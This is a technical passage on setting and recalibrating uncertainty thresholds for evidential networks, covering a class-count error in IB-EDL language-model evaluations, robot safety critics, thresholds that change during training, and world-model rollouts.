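McNamara found a mistake of this kind in published tests of language models that used IB-EDL, an evidential method that limits how much information the network can use to produce evidence. The IB-EDL paper trained a model on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four options each, and compared its vacuity on other question sets. The code scored two of those sets, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, with five classes, although 99.5% of their questions have four options. McNamara traced the setting to the code of an older method and also found it in that of a newer one.

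To isolate the effect, McNamara trained Llama3-8B with the standard evidential loss and scored the same outputs twice, the second time changing only the number of classes in the vacuity formula for the new questions.

| Question set | AUROC with four classes | AUROC with five | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.494 | 0.840 | 0.346 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.581 | 0.859 | 0.278 |
| Mathematics | 0.898 | 0.952 | 0.054 |

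The wrong class count multiplies every vacuity on the new questions by 1.25. On ARC-Easy, this error made a detector that was no better than chance appear good. On the mathematics questions, which are much less like the training data, the detector worked even with the correct class count.

The mistake can also change which shift looks largest. For IB-EDL, it made ARC-Easy seem easier to detect than mathematics, with AUROCs of 0.972 and 0.939, but the corrected values are 0.545 and 0.723. The effect isn't specific to one language model. When McNamara repeated the test with Qwen3.5-9B, correcting the mistake lowered the standard method's AUROC on ARC-Easy from 0.863 to 0.376. These differences are exact because the predictions stay the same, but each method was trained only once on each language model, so another run could easily give different AUROCs.

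If the number of classes changes in the same way for every input, the ranking can survive while the threshold fails. McNamara proves that adding one class with no evidence changes a vacuity of u to

u × (K + 1) / (K + u)

where K is the old number of classes. Higher values of u stay higher, so AUROC doesn't change. But a threshold of 0.18 with four classes corresponds to 0.215 with five. After this conversion, the input with total evidence of 20 passes in both cases. Setting the threshold directly on total evidence, at about 18.2, has the same effect.

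Neither fix works if the new class receives evidence of its own. In the IB-EDL code, the fifth class's evidence came from the model's score for the letter E, so the error differed from question to question. Entropy divided by its maximum still gave an AUROC that was too high by up to 0.311. Adding a genuine new class also requires retraining, which can change the evidence for all the other classes, so the developer has to calibrate again.

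### Changing the units or λ

In evidential regression, the epistemic variance is measured in the target's unit squared, so multiplying the target by 10 multiplies the variance by 100. If a network predicts a distance in metres with an epistemic variance of 1, converting its outputs to decimetres raises the variance to 100 for the same prediction. An alarm threshold of 2 then has to become 200, or almost every input will trigger the alarm.

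Retraining on the rescaled distances is riskier than converting the outputs. Rescaling only adds a constant to the main term of the loss, which doesn't affect training. But the penalty on evidence is proportional to the prediction error, so it becomes ten times as large, as if the developer had raised λ tenfold. The network may then learn different evidence, in which case multiplying the old threshold by 100 won't reproduce the old alarms.

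Developers often divide the target by its standard deviation before training, which can hide a change of unit between environments. If the target's standard deviation is 5 metres in A and 20 metres in B, a standardised epistemic variance of 0.04 means an epistemic standard deviation of 1 metre in A but 4 metres in B. The developer should convert the threshold back to metres before comparing the two networks.

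Changing λ has a similar effect for classifiers because it moves the target vacuity for familiar inputs. If a developer retrains a ten-class network for B with λ = 0.001 instead of 0.01, the target changes enough to affect a threshold of 0.05. That threshold would flag familiar inputs at the old target but accept them at the new one.

### Separate thresholds for three robot tasks

The best threshold may differ between tasks even when the units and the loss stay the same. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) presents a safety system for robots that learn by trial and error. Before the robot acts, a network called the safety critic predicts the risk of a future safety violation. The critic uses the evidential regression loss of Amini and colleagues, so it also outputs an epistemic variance. If either the predicted risk or the variance reaches its threshold, a recovery policy takes control and moves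 the robot somewhere safer.

For each task, Shithil and Liu recorded 50 successful and 50 failed runs and tried many pairs of thresholds. They ruled out pairs that would accept or reject almost everything and kept the pair that best separated safe from unsafe actions.

| Task | Risk threshold | Epistemic threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the middle block from a stack (simulated) | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Carry a nut to a peg (simulated) | 0.61 | 0.64 |
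| Insert a USB connector (real robot arm) | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Suppose the critic gives an action a risk of 0.50 and an epistemic variance of 0.50. In the block task, the recovery policy takes over because the risk is too high. In the USB task, it takes over because the variance is too high. In the nut task, the robot carries out the action.

The different risk thresholds don't prove the risk estimates are wrong, because a violation may be more serious in one task than in another. But Shithil and Liu chose the thresholds by how well they separated past runs, not by how serious a violation would be, so the values have no meaning outside their own task. The epistemic thresholds also differ, and they are on a log-odds scale, which has no physical unit.

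The risk scale also depends on how often the robot acts, because the critic discounts a future violation by 1% per step. A violation that is certain to happen in 40 steps should have a risk of 0.67, which is above the USB threshold. The arm takes ten steps per second, so this gives four seconds of warning. If it took twenty steps per second with the same discount, a violation four seconds away would be 80 steps ahead and have a risk of 0.45, which would not yet reach the threshold.

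Shithil and Liu tested how precise the thresholds need to be by changing both by 20% in either direction. The success rate changed by less than 8% for the blocks, 9% for the nut and 5% for the connector. They conclude that the system doesn't rely on a narrow choice of threshold, which is fair for small errors within one task. But between any two of the tasks, at least one threshold differs by more than 20%. The risk threshold, for instance, is 48% higher for the connector than for the blocks.

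The success rate is also a poor measure of whether a safety threshold works. In the block task, removing the epistemic threshold lowered the success rate only from 81% to 77% but raised the number of unsafe events during training from 154 to 234. A 20% change in the thresholds could therefore barely affect the success rate and still make the robot noticeably less safe.

#### Fixed thresholds under shift

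Shithil and Liu then tested the critic with changes such as new camera angles for the blocks, and unfamiliar objects and cable layouts around the USB slot. They kept the thresholds fixed throughout training and evaluation, so the results show what happens without recalibration.

| Task | Unsafe runs detected, familiar → shifted | Safe runs flagged, familiar → shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 92% → 73% | 6% → 12% |
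| Nut | 66% → 48% | 17% → 17% |
| USB connector | 82% → 57% | 14% → 9% |

Detection fell in all three tasks, but a new threshold wouldn't help equally in each. In the block task, the critic missed more unsafe runs and flagged more safe ones. Raising both thresholds could bring the false-alarm rate back to 6%, but the critic would still detect at most 73% of unsafe runs. In the nut task, the false-alarm rate didn't change, so recalibration has nothing to correct. In both tasks, the critic became worse at distinguishing safe runs from unsafe ones.

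The USB result is more hopeful because the false-alarm and detection rates both fell, which suggests that the thresholds had become too high for the new conditions. Lowering them until 14% of safe runs raise an alarm might recover some of the missed failures, although Shithil and Liu didn't test this. A developer who looked only at false alarms would have concluded that the system had improved, even though the share of unsafe runs it missed had risen from 18% to 43%.

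The USB result also counts against the view that these alarms detect distribution shift. The shifted runs were far from the familiar ones in the critic's internal features, with a distance above 8.5 compared with an average of about 1.2. A threshold that detected unfamiliar conditions should have flagged most of the shifted runs, but this one flagged only 9% of the safe ones. That is useful for a robot that should keep working around new objects, but the absence of an alarm does not show that a run is familiar.

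The problem also occurs outside evidential networks. An ensemble of five critics detected 82% of unsafe USB runs under familiar conditions and 43% under shifted ones. Shithil and Liu's method had the best balance of detected failures and accepted safe runs in every setting, among the methods they compared.

#### Evidence for the posterior reading

*SEVI* also contains some of the better evidence that evidential uncertainty can respond to the amount of data. Shithil and Liu collected 200 failed runs in which the robot got stuck between two ports, and trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 of them, three times each. On 50 other failures from the same place, epistemic uncertainty fell consistently as the training data increased. Every critic had trained on some failures from that place, so the drop doesn't just reflect an unknown place becoming familiar, although 20 runs may have left parts of it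 uncovered.

A posterior variance should fall roughly tenfold between 20 and 200 comparable runs, but a consistent decline doesn't establish a drop of that size. The loss could also explain the decline. Its penalty reduces evidence where prediction errors are large, and errors normally shrink with more data. The uncertainty could therefore fall because the critic predicts better, even if the uncertainty doesn't measure how many runs support the prediction.

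On the USB task, the critic's expected calibration error was 0.07 under familiar conditions and 0.09 under shifted ones, compared with 0.38 and 0.30 for the ensemble. The critic's Brier score rose from 0.04 to 0.07. These results suggest that its predicted probabilities remained reasonably accurate in the new conditions, but they don't test the epistemic variance.

A well-calibrated critic can still miss many unsafe runs. With a risk threshold of 0.65, even a perfectly calibrated critic lets through an action with a risk of 0.60 unless its epistemic variance is high. If a violation were ten times as bad as an unnecessary recovery, weighing the two errors accordingly would put the risk threshold at about 0.10. For this critic, a threshold based on how bad each error is might transfer better than one chosen to separate safe from unsafe runs in a hundred old ones, but it would still need testing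 in the new environment.

### A procedure for moving the threshold

The steps below are for a detector threshold with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

1. Compare the settings stored with the threshold. If the score, classes, units, λ or network file differ, discard the old number and calibrate again.
2. Run the network on ordinary inputs from B and compare the share above the old threshold with the rate in A.
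3. If the rates clearly differ, set a new threshold from the scores in B.
4. Label random samples of accepted and flagged inputs from B, and compare their error rates.

In the second step, a small difference in alarm rate may be due to chance. With 199 calibration inputs from A and 400 inputs from B, the alarm rate in B can easily fall between 1% and 9% even if nothing has changed, but a rate of 20% would be a clear sign of change. The developer should also check the low end of the scores, because a count of alarms wouldn't reveal that the network has become unusually confident. An example would be 5% of inputs in A having a vacuity below 0.01, compared with 30% in B.

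With 400 inputs from B, the third step puts the new threshold at the 381st smallest score. The inputs should cover the normal range of times, places and equipment in B, and the developer should remove any that the alarm is supposed to catch. The new threshold tests whether an input is unusual for B. It will flag about 5% of ordinary inputs even if the network is wrong on half of them.

Resetting the threshold can therefore remove justified warnings. If Wang and colleagues had raised their threshold until it flagged only 9.75% of the images with unfamiliar features, the same share it flagged in the first test set, the system would have accepted about 1,400 more of these images. F1 for the whole set was only 77.2%, so many of the extra diagnoses would have been wrong.

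The last step therefore needs labels. If the developer wants an error rate below 5% among accepted predictions, the earlier limit of 12 mistakes in 400 applies. Labeling about 100 flagged inputs is usually enough to see whether the alarms catch mistakes. Here are four possible results.

| Errors, accepted | Errors, flagged | Interpretation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 25% | The alarm finds mistakes and the rest meet the target | Keep the threshold |
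| 12% | 40% | The alarm finds mistakes but misses too many | Lower the threshold, then check it on new labels |
| 12% | 13% | Uncertainty hardly separates mistakes from correct answers | Try another score or retrain |
| 3% | 3% | Flagged inputs are no harder than the rest | Drop the alarm if only mistakes matter |

If the threshold was calculated from costs, the developer should skip the third step, because a higher alarm rate may be the correct response to harder inputs. The labels should instead come from predictions near the threshold, to check whether predictions with an error probability of 0.05 are still wrong about 5% of the time in B.

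A developer can avoid labelling only with good reason to believe that the change is of a specific, limited kind, such as a known change in class frequencies. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that when the shift could be of any kind, unlabelled inputs can be used to measure how the inputs changed but not to certify a threshold for each class. For example, photographs from the second hospital, which uses a stricter definition, would pass the second step with no difference in alarm rate, and only their labels would show that the diagnoses are wrong.

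## Keeping a threshold valid while training continues

A threshold can also become wrong while the environment stays the same, because further training changes the network that produces the scores. Between two checkpoints (copies of the network's weights saved at different points in training), the network may fit its data better, the developer may change how the loss terms are weighted, and an agent that learns by trial and error may collect new data. Any of these changes can raise or lower vacuity, so lower vacuity after more training doesn't necessarily mean the network has learned more.

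### A better fit and new data

A network with a large evidence target may approach it slowly. Suppose that between two checkpoints, a ten-class network's total evidence rises from 90 to 990 for a familiar image and from 40 to 190 for a foreign one. Vacuity then falls from 0.10 to 0.01 for the familiar image and from 0.20 to 0.05 for the foreign one. The foreign image still has the higher vacuity, but it no longer exceeds an alarm threshold of 0.15.

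The quality of the ranking can change too. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) used the joint likelihood that a generative model assigns to an input and its prediction. As training continued, the average likelihood rose on both training and test data, and the likelihood became a better guide to prediction errors.

Other detectors get worse with more training. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) tested text classifiers at checkpoints from 1,000 to 20,000 training steps, and longer training hurt detection in almost every case. The false-positive rate worsened more than AUROC, which is a problem for anyone using a threshold, because the false-positive rate is measured at one threshold while AUROC averages over all of them. *Unleashing Mask* (2023) found that image classifiers detected OOD inputs better at a middle stage of training than at the end, although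 their classification accuracy was still lower at that stage.

These changes won't be visible in the training curve. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) found that checkpoints of a generative image model differed considerably in their detection results even though they fitted the test data almost equally well. According to *Average of Pruning* (2023), AUROC can vary sharply even between neighbouring checkpoints late in training. None of these detectors is evidential, but the evidential loss doesn't constrain the evidence for out-of-distribution inputs either, so there is no reason to expect evidential detectors to be more stable.

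In reinforcement learning, the agent's policy (the rule that chooses its actions) determines what data the network gets next. If a robot learns to reach a new part of the room, its alarm rate may rise even though the network hasn't changed. Once the network has trained on data from the new part, the uncertainty there should fall. Both changes are correct, and a developer who moved the threshold to cancel them out would lose useful information.

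A better policy can also change the scale of the scores. Many of these networks predict future reward, which grows as the agent improves. If typical rewards triple and the relative uncertainty stays the same, the epistemic variance becomes nine times as large.

### A threshold under a changing λ

Sensoy and colleagues raise λ during training. It equals a tenth of the epoch number (an epoch is one pass through the training data) up to epoch 10, then stays at 1. They start low so that the network has time to learn difficult images before the regularizer pulls its evidence for those images to zero.

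Applying such a schedule to the log loss with the simple regularizer shows how it can affect a threshold. With ten classes, the target vacuity is 10/(10 + 1/λ).

| Epoch | λ | Target total evidence | Target vacuity | Predicted probability of a certain class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.18 |

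A threshold of 0.7 would accept a familiar input at the target for epoch 1 and flag the same input at the target for epoch 5. The calculation doesn't depend on what the network knows. Vacuity rises while the network is learning, so a developer who read it as Bayesian uncertainty would wrongly conclude that the network was forgetting its training data.

This is only an illustration, and a real network would lag behind a target that moves every epoch. The original method of Sensoy and colleagues used squared error and a regularizer that excludes evidence for the correct class, and its optimum has no such formula. If an input's label is certain, their regularizer is zero as long as the wrong classes get no evidence, so the target vacuity is 0 at every λ. For an input with two possible classes, one with probability 0.9, a numerical calculation gives a target of about 0.15 at λ = 0.1 and 0.31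 at λ = 1. The original schedule should therefore mostly affect ambiguous inputs.

The easiest solution is to wait until λ is constant and the scores have settled, because the schedule can't move the threshold after that. But a developer who needs an alarm during training, for example on a robot that learns in the real world, has to handle the changes as they happen.

### Following, decaying or freezing the threshold

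Three recent methods use an uncertainty threshold during training, and each treats it differently. Only one uses evidential uncertainty. All three use the threshold to direct learning rather than to raise a safety alarm, so a bad threshold mostly wastes training time or reduces performance.

#### A threshold that follows the uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (Rajakrishnan, Desell and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to play simple games using a memory of past steps. The method stores a step twice if it earned a reward and its epistemic variance exceeds a threshold, so the agent trains on that step more often. The variance comes from the evidential regression method of Amini and colleagues.

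The threshold at training step t is α × exp(−βt), where α and β are settings of the method rather than outputs of the network. The method keeps resetting α to the 99th percentile of the stored uncertainties. Every 5,000 steps, it also raises β by 5% if the recent average uncertainty is below the threshold, or lowers β by 5% if the average is above it.

These small adjustments have a large effect. The initial β alone would only halve the threshold over all 2.5 million training steps. But if the 99th percentile is five times the average uncertainty, the adjustments would bring the threshold down to the average after about 300,000 steps and keep it nearby.

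Rajakrishnan and colleagues assume that epistemic uncertainty falls as the agent trains, so the method gradually stops storing steps twice. A threshold that stays near the average uncertainty may not have this effect, because many steps will still exceed it however low the average gets. The method only needs a score that correctly ranks steps from around the same time, even if a variance of 0.1 means different things early and late in training.

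The method beat two other uncertainty-aware agents in four of five miniature Atari games but did worse than both on two of four simpler tasks. Rajakrishnan and colleagues didn't test a version with a fixed threshold, so the experiments don't show whether having the threshold follow the uncertainty helped.

*AdaThink-Med* (2025) applies a similar idea to a language model that answers medical questions. Its threshold is a smoothed quantile of the difficulty scores in recent batches. The threshold drifted down as the model improved, then leveled off. The paper describes it as a relative boundary rather than an absolute one.

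#### A threshold that decays on a schedule

Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, start with a robot policy that works moderately well and train a small second policy to correct it. The robot follows the base policy alone when that policy's uncertainty is below a threshold, and adds the correction otherwise.

One version of the uncertainty score measures the distance from the current state to the nearest state in the base policy's training data, and the other measures the variance among an ensemble of base policies. Neither is evidential. The threshold decays exponentially to zero regardless of the scores.

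In one task, where a robot moves a can, the ensemble threshold starts at 0.2 and decays by a factor of e every 500,000 steps. A state with a variance of 0.05 counts as certain until about step 690,000 and as uncertain after that. The base policy is frozen, so its uncertainty about that state never changes. The threshold falls because the second policy should have learned enough by then to take over.

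Dodeja and colleagues compared this schedule with two alternatives. A constant threshold kept the robot from improving much on the base policy. A threshold that decayed to a minimum above zero ended with a lower success rate than one that decayed to zero. This is good evidence for handing over control gradually, but it doesn't support using the same schedule for an alarm. Vacuity is always above zero, so an alarm threshold that decayed to zero would eventually flag every input.

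The method also assumes that the base policy is right when it is certain. This assumption failed on two kitchen tasks whose training data included undirected behaviour. The robot couldn't improve on its base policy when it used the distance score. The ensemble score worked better, so the problem was partly the choice of score, not only the threshold.

#### A threshold frozen after warm-up

In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) train a world model to predict a robot's movements up to 32 steps ahead. Early in training, the later predictions are so poor that learning from them wastes computation. The method therefore stops each simulation, or rollout, when uncertainty reaches a threshold, but never before the fourth step. They measure uncertainty as the variance among either five prediction heads or ten runs with Monte Carlo dropout.

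The best version sets its threshold at the end of a warm-up phase, based on the typical uncertainty two steps ahead, and then keeps it fixed. As the model learns, uncertainty falls and the rollouts get longer. But a fixed threshold depends on the absolute scale of the score, so the rollouts would also get longer if the five heads became more similar for a reason other than learning.

With the five heads, the model needed 72% fewer rollout steps to match the accuracy of a model that always predicted 32 steps ahead. With dropout, the threshold depended heavily on the share of units dropped, rising from 0.083 at 10% to 0.385 at 80%. At dropout rates of 10% and 40%, most rollouts stayed at the four-step minimum, so the threshold set during warm-up was apparently too low for the rest of training.

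Even the success with five heads is weak evidence that the uncertainty was accurate. Zymla and colleagues recorded the rollout lengths from their runs and trained new models with the same lengths but no uncertainty threshold, and the new models were just as accurate. The benefit therefore came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them over time. Uncertainty helped find a good schedule automatically, but the threshold didn't have to be right for any particular state.

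Shithil and Liu also kept their thresholds fixed during online training, although theirs did act as safety alarms and used evidential uncertainty.

#### The same change under each rule

The table shows how each rule would affect a developer's alarm rate, assuming the score falls with learning.

| Change between checkpoints | Threshold follows scores | Threshold decays | Threshold frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
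| A new λ doubles every score | No change, correctly | More alarms, wrongly | More alarms, wrongly |
| The network learns and every score halves | No change, wrongly | Depends on the schedule | Fewer alarms, correctly |
| The agent enters unfamiliar states with double the scores | No lasting change, wrongly | More alarms, correctly | More alarms, correctly |

The correct response depends on why the scores changed, so none of the rules is right in all three cases. A developer has to find the cause before moving the threshold.

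### Observed and imagined states

An agent that plans with a world model also has to judge states it has only imagined. A threshold set on observed states may not work for these, even at the same checkpoint.

Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, studied a driving agent in a simulator. They trained a small classifier to detect obstacles ahead from the world model's internal state. When the state included information from the current camera image, the classifier's AUROC was 0.85. It fell to 0.79 after one imagined step and 0.71 after fifteen, so the state apparently held less information about obstacles the further ahead the model predicted.

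The agent's uncertainty gave no warning of this. It was measured as disagreement among five prediction heads, and its AUROC for distinguishing scenes with and without obstacles was 0.52 after one imagined step and 0.51 after fifteen. The agent avoided no obstacles unless the simulator supplied their positions. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the heads all predicted the same future, in which the obstacle had disappeared.

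This explanation is plausible, but the study tested only one trained model. The obstacle classifier was trained only on observed states, so it may have done worse on imagined ones partly because they look different. Kwon and colleagues reply that such a mismatch would cause a single drop rather than a steady decline, but it could also cause a steady decline if imagined states become less like observed ones with every step.

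The study also measured disagreement only in imagined rollouts, so it doesn't show an uncertainty score that worked on observed states and then failed. Obstacle detection is an indirect test too, because there is no reason to expect the heads to disagree about a familiar obstacle. A more informative test would be whether disagreement was higher in the rollouts that lost the obstacle than in those that kept it.

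A better score might not have saved this agent. Its planner gave a small bonus to futures with high disagreement to encourage exploration, so a correct warning could have made a dangerous route more attractive. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, treats a wrong uncertainty estimate and a correct warning that the planner ignores as separate failures. Recalibrating or replacing the score addresses only the wrong estimate, so a developer whose planner ignores warnings has to change the planner.

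A 5% false-alarm rate on observed states therefore does not guarantee any particular rate on imagined ones. The scale of the uncertainty can differ between the two, as well as the ranking. In the warm-up measurements by Zymla and colleagues, typical uncertainty was 0.081 two steps ahead and 0.133 eight steps ahead. A threshold of 0.1 could be reasonable at the second step but flag most ordinary predictions at the eighth.

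A developer can use held-out recordings to calibrate a separate threshold for each imagined step. The world model starts from a real state and predicts forward using the recorded actions, and the uncertainty scores at each step set the threshold for that step. Comparing the predictions with what happened also shows whether high scores go with large errors. The calibration covers only actions like those in the recordings, and a planner may consider very different ones.

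*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) takes a simpler approach. In every round of training, it resets the threshold using a quantile of the uncertainty one step after real states. This keeps the threshold up to date with the network, but the method still limits the length of its rollouts because errors accumulate over many steps. When Wen and colleagues add up imagined rewards, they give later steps less weight as uncertainty increases instead of using a single cut-off, but their regularizer still sets the scale of that uncertainty.

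### A procedure for every checkpoint

The procedure below keeps a detector's false-alarm rate near 5% during training. It needs two held-out sets of ordinary inputs, 999 to set the threshold and 1,000 to check it, plus examples of foreign inputs that the alarm should catch. None of these may enter training. In reinforcement learning, this means keeping whole episodes out of the agent's memory.

1. Set the threshold at the 950th smallest of the 999 scores.
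2. At every later checkpoint, apply the same threshold to the 1,000 check inputs and the foreign examples.
3. Keep the threshold while it flags between 3% and 7% of the check inputs.
4. If the rate leaves that band, find out why before changing anything.
5. If the scale has changed, compute a new threshold from the new scores of the same 999 inputs.
6. Check whether the new threshold still catches the foreign examples.

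The band allows for chance variation. If nothing has changed, the measured rate for sets of this size varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so it will rarely fall outside 3% to 7%. Smaller sets need a wider band.

The band applies only to detector thresholds. A threshold calculated from costs needs the same check at each checkpoint as in a new environment, using labelled predictions near the threshold.

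#### Fixed and fresh inputs

The inputs in the fixed check set never change, so the set can't show whether the agent has started to visit new states. The developer should therefore also score fresh inputs from the current policy before the network trains on them. Comparing the alarm rates on the fixed and fresh inputs helps to identify whether a change comes from the network or from new states.

| Alarm rate, fixed set | Alarm rate, fresh inputs | Likely cause | Response |
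|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | No important change | Keep the threshold |
| 20% | 20% | The network now scores familiar inputs higher | Check λ and accuracy, then recalibrate |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | Evidence has grown, through learning or a change of scale | Test for real learning |
| 5% | 20% | The policy has reached unfamiliar states | Keep the threshold and label some of the flagged inputs |

An alarm rate of 20% on the fixed set can also mean that continued training has made the network less accurate on those inputs. If so, the extra alarms are justified, and resetting the threshold would hide the problem.

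In the last case, the developer may eventually decide that the new states are ordinary. The developer should then add some of them to the reference sets, but keep the old inputs in a separate set so that later checkpoints can still be compared with earlier ones.

#### Real learning or a change of scale

When evidence has grown, the developer can compare it across three groups of held-out inputs: familiar inputs, inputs like the newly added data, and foreign inputs. The table shows typical total evidence in two idealised cases.

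| Inputs | Old checkpoint | After a change of scale | After learning from new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar from the start | 100 | 1,000 | 110 |
| Like the new data | 20 | 200 | 90 |
| Foreign | 10 | 100 | 10 |

A pure change of scale multiplies the evidence for every group by about the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. Learning should mainly raise the evidence for inputs like the new data, and it should also reduce errors on those inputs. If the evidence rises but errors don't fall, the network may just have become more confident, although noisy outcomes can hide a small improvement.

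Real results will be less clear, because changing λ can also affect the groups differently. Shen and colleagues found better detection at small λ in their experiments, which suggests such an effect.

The developer can get a better answer from a control run, training a copy of the old checkpoint for the same number of updates with the same loss weights but without the new data. If the copy's evidence for the new kind of input rises just as much, the new data didn't cause the increase. If λ changed as well, a second copy trained with the old λ and the new data shows how much of the change came from λ. These runs take extra computation, so they make most sense before an important decision, such as letting a robot work without supervision.

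Even a positive result doesn't show that the amount of evidence is correct, so the developer still needs the held-out threshold.

#### After a reset

If the old checkpoint flagged 80% of the foreign examples at a 5% false-alarm rate and the new one flags 55%, the ranking has worsened, and the developer needs different weights rather than a different threshold. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints may help, since *Average of Pruning* found that averaging made detection much more stable.

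Another option is to keep the old checkpoint as the detector and use the new one for predictions. This doubles the computation for each input, which gives up the main advantage of an evidential network. The old checkpoint will also keep flagging everything the new one has learned since, so this option works better for a network that is only being refined than for an agent that is still exploring.

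If the developer uses the reference sets to choose among many checkpoints, the chosen checkpoint's results on those sets will look slightly too good. The developer should therefore set the deployment threshold using ordinary inputs that were not used to make that choice, scored once with the final weights.
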